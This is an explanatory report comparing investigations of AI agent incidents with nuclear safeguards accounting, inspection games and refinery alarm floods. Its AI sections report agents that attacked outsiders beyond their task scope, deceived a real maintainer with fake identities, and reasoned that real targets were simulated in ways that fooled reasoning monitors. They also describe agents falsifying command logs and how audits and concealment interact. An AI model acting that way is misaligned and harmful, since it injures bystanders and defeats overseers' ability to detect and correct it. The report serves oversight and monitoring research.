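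The research model had at least tested whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion, as it did again in 75% of replays. Like Mythos 5, it interpreted the evidence differently while working than a separate copy did. It classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for the copy. When Anthropic then gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had disappeared.

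The timing of a correction also mattered. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the agent read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These results make it harder to interpret the test used in the shutdown experiments, which gave agents a clearer instruction. Investigators might conclude that the agent had merely been confused if they put the reminder last, but that it was defiant if they put it three turns earlier.

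### AISI's replay test

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic version of this test for AISI. It is a form of active diagnosis, like halving the inflow to the water tank.

1. The researchers take the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 is about to submit the malicious code, and condense it into a summary. Agents on long tasks often continue from such summaries, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.
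2. They replace words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly describe real people and systems as simulated, with neutral ones.
3. They add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer is a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent is on the real internet. They use 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 additions, chosen at random, with 25 runs for each number.
4. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model, which has no internet access, makes up realistic results for its tool calls, so nothing reaches a real person.
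5. Separately, they give the model the edited summary and ask it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the task.

The last two steps contain the same information, so a difference between them shows how the model's answers to questions differ from its behavior during a task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate is at least 89% with 95% confidence. These figures count preparing an attack as continuing it, so the agent did not necessarily deliver malicious code in every run.

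The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition worked far better than the 16 pieces of evidence alone, but it was not reliable.

Those three runs come closest to deliberate misbehavior, since the agent had both the facts and the rule in its context. In one of them, it reasoned about the contradictory statements in the summary and how to disguise the malicious code. However, Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a summary is an unusual place for a rule, and an agent might give a rule there less weight than an instruction from the user. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

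In the other runs, the gap between the agent's answers and its actions does not prove that the agent knew it was harming someone when it attacked. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the questions and the task runs were separate tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues partly closed this gap by asking Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 additions. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Its answers had shifted in the same direction in the PyPI run. An answer an agent gives before resuming work may therefore differ from the one it would give twenty turns later.

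Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident. According to Tech Times UK, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In a separate test with added evidence that the targets were real, it stopped in 5%. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early did reduce attacks.

Other models showed a similar gap. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most slight for Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

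The researchers also read the reasoning in the runs where a model attacked. Depending on the model, the reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of those runs, often while also stating that the targets were simulated. Opus 5, for example, wrote that it should weigh the risk of harming real people, investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked. The reasoning in the other 43% to 89% of runs did not mention harm, so a monitor that searches for signs that the model thought it was doing wrong would find nothing in them.

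### Arguments that all point the same way

To study how the models justified themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of argument for the maintainer being simulated, all of which they considered clearly invalid. They then asked a model whether the maintainer was real and counted how often each type appeared.

One of these arguments relied on a file named CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's project. Such files contain instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from the file's presence that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file, so it doesn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. Another argument relied on routine network traffic to GitHub, the site that hosted the project, as a sign that the exercise's designers had staged the maintainer.

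Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of skill doesn't explain them well. All of the invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches the conclusion its task needs despite the evidence. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

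The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it first appears, because the maintainer really was human and any wrong answer had to be "simulated". A model that expects everything in a hacking exercise to be staged would make the same errors without any motive. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use a task that the agent can complete only if the target is real. A motivated reasoner should then make bad arguments that the target is real, while a model with a fixed expectation should still call it simulated.

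### One hundred other scenarios

The incident might have been peculiar to one challenge, so AISI built 100 simulated challenges. In each, the agent has a permitted target and starts with a summary of failed attempts to break into it. A language model simulates everything else, including the open internet. The evaluation measures how far the agent goes towards attacking an outsider, from researching a possible victim to trying to deliver malicious code. AISI had already used it on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes.

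Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the scenarios, with 200 to 500 runs for each. They also examined the explanations models gave in their reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
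| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult, so a more capable version of GPT-5.5 might attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, the model reached its text limit before the test ended.

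The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic simulated an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, those two models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. Neither set of figures is strong evidence of how often a model would attack outsiders in ordinary work.

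### When the model suspects a simulation

All these replays and scenarios are simulations, so a model that notices something artificial in its tool results and concludes that the maintainer does not exist is correct, regardless of what is in the summary. If it then attacks, the attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis. The share was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Most models considered at some point whether services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were not. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold.

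A model may also suspect that researchers are testing whether it behaves well, which can make it look better than it is. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified such a purpose in 45% of answers. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so AISI cannot tell whether they have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

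Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic. According to XenoSpectrum, it suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' behavior. This suggestion has some experimental support, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But Anthropic is cautious about its own simulation, in which the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

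Mythos 5 suspected a simulation when its targets were real, so that suspicion is not a reason to dismiss the attacks as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the environment as simulated in its reasoning. Their other evidence is also limited, because it comes only from hacking exercises and much of it consists of reasoning and answers written by the models under investigation.

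### Four readings of the attacks

The investigators have proposed four main explanations for what happened, and each makes a prediction that a replay can test.

| Explanation | Who has proposed it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest false belief | Anthropic, in July 2026 | Good evidence that the target is real stops the attack |
| Carelessness | Anthropic, since September, as "recklessness" | The agent rarely considers harm, but stops if something forces it to |
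| Motivated reasoning | AISI, and Anthropic as "biased reasoning" | The agent explains away evidence that would require it to stop |
| Training that works for direct questions but not for long tasks | AISI, as a hypothesis | The agent answers questions correctly and attacks anyway |

The replays weaken the explanation of an honest false belief most. If Mythos 5 had held such a belief, its attack rate should have fallen as the evidence mounted, but in AISI's test the rate stayed the same through all 16 additions. An honest false belief better explains the behavior of Opus 4.7, which mostly left the real company alone once it saw that it had no permission. But Opus 4.7 had ample reason to ask about permission earlier, so carelessness probably also played a part.

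Carelessness is consistent with the many attacks in which a model never mentioned harm, and with the finding that reminders made Mythos 5 stop if it read them immediately before acting. But carelessness alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 withdrew its admissions when challenged, or why its answers became less accurate as evidence accumulated.

Motivated reasoning explains both of these, because an agent that has already put effort into a plan has more to justify. If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink when the agent has less to gain. The research model was willing to quit when it had an exit, which is consistent with this, but that experiment measured whether it gave up, not whether it began to read the evidence fairly. A better test would give an agent a permitted way to finish its task and then ask it whether the maintainer is real.

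AISI's hypothesis about training concerns where the behavior came from, so it can be true whether the behavior was motivated reasoning or carelessness. Alignment training may have taught Mythos 5 to answer direct questions well without improving its behavior as much hours into a difficult task. This predicts the gap in the replay test. It also predicts similar gaps for other rules and other long tasks, but the hacking exercises can't show whether those exist.

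Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching false conclusions that let them finish tasks. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during training. Anthropic therefore doubts that its training tasks directly encouraged this reasoning, and it found no single root cause.

Mythos 5 may instead have known that its targets were real and written otherwise. Anthropic looked for signs of this with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. At 234 points in the PyPI run, the model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment, and at 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

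Anthropic judged the AISI incident more harshly than its own incidents on honesty. In its September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic stated that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic considered the two Mythos 5 incidents comparably serious overall. The deception of the maintainer does not show whether the agent believed the maintainer was real, because an agent that took the maintainer for a character in the exercise would also have had to fool that character to win.

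Whether the attacks count as deliberate misbehavior may depend on which moment an investigator examines. When Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it would usually have acknowledged, if asked, that the plan might harm real systems. By the time it published the code, it would almost always have denied this. An investigator who looked only at the publication could find a sincere false belief and miss that the agent may have knowingly taken a risk when it committed to the plan. Even for the earlier moment, the agent's answer to a question is only indirect evidence of what it had considered on its own.

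### A false belief that also convinces the monitor

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on it to interpret the agent's actions. If the agent writes "this person is real, but I will deceive them anyway", the monitor can easily recognize the deception as deliberate. If the agent writes that the person is a character in an exercise, the same actions look like part of the assignment, and everything the agent does next is consistent with that explanation.

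Anthropic tested how its current monitors would have handled its incidents. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning after a run would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI. They would have missed that one because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the attack as harmless. Monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behavior. Claude Code's classifier, which does not see the agent's prose, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

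The sentence "this is a simulation" is poor evidence of why an agent acted as it did. An agent would write it whether it was correct, had made an honest mistake, or had talked itself into a convenient conclusion. The sentence is also usually true in hacking exercises, so a monitor that treated it as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

An agent's statement that it is in a simulation is a much more useful warning in ordinary work, where it is nearly always false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. An operator could have somebody check such cases and correct the agent before it does anything risky.

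A monitor could also check the claim against the tool results instead of relying on the agent's interpretation. Anthropic's experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 suggests a way to do this. A copy that sees one result at a time isn't following a plan that could bias its judgment, so it can provide a second assessment of the same evidence. Before using it as an alarm, the operator would need to know how often such a copy mistakes a good simulation for the real internet. If that rate were also 79%, the copy's verdict would not help tell the two apart.

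## Missing nuclear material, which may be a measurement error, a leak or a theft

Staff at plants that process plutonium have long had to tell honest errors from deliberate misbehavior. When the records show more plutonium than staff can find, the cause may be a measurement error, a leak or a theft. A thief can try to disguise a theft as a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the methods its inspectors use.

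### The material balance

Inspectors start with the *material unaccounted for* (MUF), the difference between what the books say a plant should hold and what a stocktake finds:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but it finds only 560 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. This is the same mass balance as for the water tank, added up over a year.

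If the plutonium is in items that staff can count, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, handles liquids and powders, so every term in the equation contains some measurement error. If the four errors are independent and have standard errors σ₁ to σ₄, the standard error of MUF is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

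For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an overall uncertainty of 1%. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, this gives a standard error of 80 kg. Material unaccounted for (MUF) of 40 kg is therefore no reason to suspect a loss. But the IAEA treats just 8 kg of plutonium as a *significant quantity*, an amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, or about 263 kg in total (3.29 × 80 kg).

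| True loss in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA gives as a typical choice, the last figure rises to about 318 kg.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. By the same formula, the smallest loss that annual accounts could reliably detect there was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA's expected uncertainty was already 1% then. This 1% benchmark dates from the 1970s, and a particular plant may do better.

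### More frequent balances

A plant can reduce the uncertainty by balancing its material accounts more often. The example plant handles about 154 kg a week, so a 1% uncertainty is only 1.5 kg. If staff could measure the stock inside the plant perfectly, a weekly balance would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about 98% of the time, with one false alarm every 19 years.

However, as Lyman points out, a full stocktake takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment and measure what they find. Plants can instead estimate the stock while the process is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy, but these estimates add error. If each one has a standard error of 5 kg, the standard error of a weekly balance rises from 1.5 kg to about 7 kg, almost a significant quantity.

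Slow losses are harder to detect. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, too little to stand out in one balance. The cumulative-sum test adds up the weekly figures, which helps if their errors are independent. The standard error for the whole year would then be about 11 kg instead of 80 kg, but the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would still be only about 18%. If a badly calibrated scale reads 1% too high all year, the errors do not cancel. The IAEA notes that repeating a measurement cannot reduce such a systematic error.

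A series of balances can also help identify the cause. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so a counting mistake usually reverses itself. If staff overlook a 5 kg container at the end of May and find it in June, the MUF is 5 kg too high in May and 5 kg too low in June. If a thief takes the container, the MUF does not drop in June to offset the May excess.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors' own measurements

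Inspectors also need evidence that doesn't depend on how accurately the operator weighs plutonium. The IAEA puts seals on containers, films storage areas and installs radiation detectors at openings through which material could leave. If the books are 100 kg short but no detector or camera shows anything unusual, a measurement error or a leak inside the building becomes more likely.

This evidence can be wrong too. Workers sometimes break a seal by accident, and the IAEA cautions that a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material. Inspectors measure the contents to check whether any is missing.

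Inspectors also measure a random sample of containers and compare the results with the operator's figures, because a thief with access to the accounts could falsify them so that they balance. A disagreement could mean that the operator's figures were falsified or that an instrument was faulty. Inspectors also have to protect their own evidence. Their equipment is designed to show signs of tampering, and digital authentication lets them check that data came from a particular camera or detector.

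### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in England, had tanks that hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh the dissolved fuel. Movement of one tank gradually broke the pipe that fed it. The leak had begun by late August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, and lasted about eight months.

The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. In the summer of 2004, the difference between the amount of material sent to the plant and the amount measured there was slightly outside its normal range, but the accounting staff were not worried. In March 2005 they found a large discrepancy and took it for an error in a complex calculation. Staff and managers thought that a modern plant with welded pipes could not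 lose so much material, so they believed the mistake had to be in the paperwork.

A new calculation in April confirmed that about 19 tonnes of uranium was missing. On 20 April, a remote camera showed 83,000 litres of radioactive liquid on the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the liquid held 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). None of it escaped the cell, and nobody was hurt.

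Other measurements could have distinguished a leak from a paperwork error months earlier. Samples from the cell's drainage pits contained uranium, including one from August 2004 with 50 grams per litre, but nobody acted on them. A gauge that should have warned of rising liquid still showed a normal level when the camera revealed the leak. The Department of Energy blames an incorrect air flow and Livens and Bodel blame a stuck float, but both are faults in the monitor's own equipment.

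The accounts did eventually reveal the leak, although they were meant to check for diversion and could take more than a month to produce results. Lyman is more critical, noting that the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational" in 2001, yet the losses grew for months before anyone noticed.

### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003, Japan's government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The ministry in charge immediately denied that anyone could have removed the plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). An official quoted by Dawn blamed the shortfall mostly on poor measurement and miscalculation.

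In April the ministry reduced the shortfall to 59 kg and attributed the difference to a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). According to Lyman, the revised accounts attributed 106 kg of the reduction to plutonium in liquid waste, 12 kg to plutonium in the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium.

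The best evidence for an innocent explanation came from the IAEA's own measurements. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the liquid waste tanks. By 1998 the results showed that the operator's figures for the waste were wrong, and the plant later improved its methods. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

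The revised accounts still left 59 kg unaccounted for. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the new figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure. Under the 1% benchmark, the standard error for all the plutonium expected from the plant is roughly 71 kg. The original 206 kg was nearly three times that, but the remaining 59 kg is below it. The revised accounts are therefore no evidence of a theft, but they could not have revealed a loss of 8 kg either.

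At a separate fuel factory in Tokai, a dispute over missing plutonium could be settled only by recovering it. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, and the operator believed it was stuck in the production line. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials had found it as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. But the instrument that measured the dust in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Lyman writes that the IAEA therefore could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, and asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

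Staff at THORP and officials in Japan both first attributed the missing material to errors in the figures. That explanation is often right, because large plants produce discrepancies all the time. At THORP it delayed the discovery of a real loss because nobody promptly checked it against evidence that could have proved it wrong.

### A cause that can choose its moment

A thief can choose when to steal and how much, and so may avoid stocktakes and keep each loss within the measurement error. The timing and size of a leak don't depend on what a stocktake would detect, so years of small discrepancies are better evidence against a leak than against theft.

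Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, treat the problem as a game between an inspector and an *inspectee*, who may want to break the rules and plans any violation strategically. In a simple version with invented numbers, the inspectee gains 1 point from a violation if nobody inspects and loses 9 points if somebody does. The inspector loses 1 point by inspecting and 20 points by missing a violation. An inspection always reveals a violation in time to prevent harm.

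If the inspector never checked, the inspectee would always cheat. But if the inspectee never cheated, the inspector would stop checking to save resources, and the inspectee would again gain by cheating. When neither side knows the other's plan, the game has an equilibrium in which the inspector checks 10% of the time and the inspectee cheats 5% of the time. At those rates, neither side can do better by changing its behavior.

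The inspector does better by announcing a rate and sticking to it. If the inspectee knows the inspector will check 11% of the time, cheating has an expected value of 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9, or −0.1, so the inspectee complies. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* states the general result that announcing the inspection procedure makes the inspectee comply with certainty, while some illegal behavior remains in equilibrium if the procedure is secret. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar conclusion for inspections that can raise false alarms, under what they call reasonable assumptions.

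The inspector announces the inspection rate but must keep the dates secret. The IAEA carries out random inspections of fuel factories at short notice, and operators submit their operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. An operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether an inspector will check them. A company could likewise require an AI agent to file its reports before the company randomly selects which ones a person will check.

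### Interference that no residual reveals

Even perfectly accurate sensors cannot detect every kind of deliberate interference. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) studied computer-controlled physical systems, such as power grids, in which an attacker can disturb both the process and the measurements. They proved that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the system's *zero dynamics*, internal changes that do not affect the measured outputs. Every residual then stays at zero, as it would in a healthy system.

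As with an undiagnosable valve fault, a better algorithm cannot remove this limit if it uses the same measurements. But Pasqualetti and colleagues also show how to tell from a system's structure whether undetectable attacks exist, which could help a designer decide where to add a sensor that the attacker does not control.

The theorem applies to systems with known equations, so we cannot use it to predict which violations by a language model a monitor would miss. Its lesson for agents is that a clean record is weak evidence of good behavior if the agent could have influenced everything in it.

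### Random audits of AI agents

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to this problem. In its model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and can put effort into hiding the unauthorised one, for example by rewriting its command history. The company running the agent decides how often to audit and how severely to penalise a violation.

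A violation stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the net gain:

*a* × *d* × *S* > *g* − *k*

Here *a* is the share of runs the company audits, *d* is the chance that an audit still finds the evidence after any concealment, *S* is the penalty, *g* is the gain from the violation and *k* is what the agent gives up to hide it. The condition must hold for every concealment method the agent could use.

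Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violation is worth 10 points to an agent and the penalty is 1,000 points. An audit always finds the evidence if the agent doesn't conceal it. The agent can give up 4 points to conceal the evidence, which reduces the chance that an audit finds it to 20%.

| Share of runs audited | Value of violating openly | Value of violating and concealing | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
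|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 5.2 | Violate openly | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | −5 | 3 | Violate and conceal | 0.3% |
| 4% | −30 | −2 | Comply | None |

Raising the audit rate from 0.4% to 1.5% makes the agent less likely to be caught, because it starts to hide its actions. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that still violate conceal more, so the share of them that auditors catch can fall. Fewer detected violations could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more.

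If the agent could instead erase the evidence completely by giving up 9 points, *d* would be zero and the violation would always gain it 1 point overall. No audit rate or penalty could then deter it. The company would have to make the agent give up more than 10 points to erase the evidence, keep a copy of the log that the agent cannot alter, or reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether it faces an audit, and the penalty can be larger than losing the task's reward. If an agent can use resources to find out about the audit, rare audits with severe penalties are especially vulnerable, because the information is worth so much to the agent.

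Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the attacks on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had found the answers and wanted to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some agents also developed ways to falsify a record of their commands.

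The evidence of the main violation survived these efforts, so according to Gans and Holden, the other two conditions had failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them only the credit for the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating. Credit for stopping would have changed the first incentive. Anthropic's replays give this remedy some support, since its research model quit an impossible task every time once it could do so without penalty.

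Signs of concealment can also help investigators tell deliberate violations from honest errors. An agent that misread a date has little reason to rewrite its command history, so an altered log is strong evidence that the agent knew it had something to hide. Like a broken seal, an altered log can have an innocent explanation, such as an agent deleting old entries to free up space. An agent might also have made an honest mistake and then deliberately covered it up.

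The model's main weakness is its assumption about how agents respond to penalties. A company can write a penalty of 1,000 points into a training objective, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that this need not change how the agent ranks its actions. Audits also cannot deter an agent that does not realise it is breaking a rule. The archive agent that trusted a fast clock would delete the same 400 records under any audit policy. If auditors mistook its error for a violation and training penalised the agent severely, it might learn to hide its mistakes.

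## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and research on alarm floods

Refinery operators sometimes have only minutes to work out what is wrong, whereas an inspector of nuclear accounts may have weeks. Hundreds of alarms can reach the operators in those minutes. An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. One of the best-known preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

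### The shut valve

That morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery. Lightning started a fire that shut down the unit that distilled the crude oil. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), every unit fed by the distillation unit also shut down during the morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels.

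In the cracker, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes that led to the flare, a stack that burns off waste gas. A drum in front of the flare was meant to catch liquid, but there was too much for it to handle, and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and reached an ignition source 110 metres away. The explosion, some five hours after the trouble began, disabled the flare system. The safest course was then to cool the nearby vessels and let the fires burn, which they did until Tuesday evening.

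HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. According to the regulator's full 1997 investigation report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. About 87% of the plant's alarms were marked high priority, so the priorities did little to show which ones mattered. The operators missed an alarm for a high liquid level in the flare drum.

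The operators also had no display that gave an overview of the process. A mass balance like the water tank's could have revealed the problem with the valve, because liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving through an outlet shown as open. In the terms used for AI agents, the operators faced a sensor fault, and the alarms gave them more readings without indicating which one was wrong.

Better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

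### Limits on the number of alarms

After the accident, the regulator called for plants to make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and to limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It added that the safety of a plant should not ultimately depend on somebody's response to an alarm. It also commissioned a survey of chemical and power plants, which Bransby and Jenkinson (1998), in *Alarming performance*, describe. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports the survey's conclusion that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable. The surveyed control rooms averaged one alarm every two minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

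In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports the release of the guide's fourth edition. An American standard, ISA-18.2, sets similar limits. The table lists the main limits and two measured rates for comparison.

| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | What the figure describes |
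|---|---|
| About 1 | Target for normal operation in both documents |
| About 2 | Manageable |
| 5 | Average in the British survey, and a rate that EEMUA's 1999 guide considered likely to demand too much |
| More than 10 | Start of an alarm flood |
| More than 20 | "Hard to cope with" after an upset, according to EEMUA's 1999 guide |
| About 125 | Last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, if the two operators shared the alarms equally |

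IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a British chemical engineers' institution, explains that the target is low because an operator is expected to need about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. By the guide's definition, a flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. If successive ten-minute periods brought 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood would last for the middle three. The ISA-18.2 target is for a plant to spend less than 1% of its time in floods, or about seven hours a month.

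Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that these limits are cautious. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers spent an hour at a simulator, handling between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms at the slower pace take about 13 minutes, so a queue built up at the highest rate. At that pace, two operators would have needed about an hour to handle the 275 alarms at Milford Haven.

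But the people in the experiment only had to answer alarms. Chemical Processing points out that real operators also monitor and adjust the process and talk to colleagues, so an alarm rate means little unless you know the rest of their workload.

### Forty million events at sea

Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, has compared recent alarm logs with the industrial limits. Its *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes data from 11 ships, covering more than 2,000 days and 40 million logged events. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, or 17.5 every ten minutes, which is above the rate at which a flood begins. Its engineering officers had estimated 22 an hour. They may have stopped noticing most of the alarms, counted only those that seemed to matter, or both.

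MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that the worst ten minutes in the data brought 4,691 alarms, nearly eight a second. Fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour. Even that benchmark allows five alarms every ten minutes, a rate EEMUA's guide had called likely to be excessive for a plant operator.

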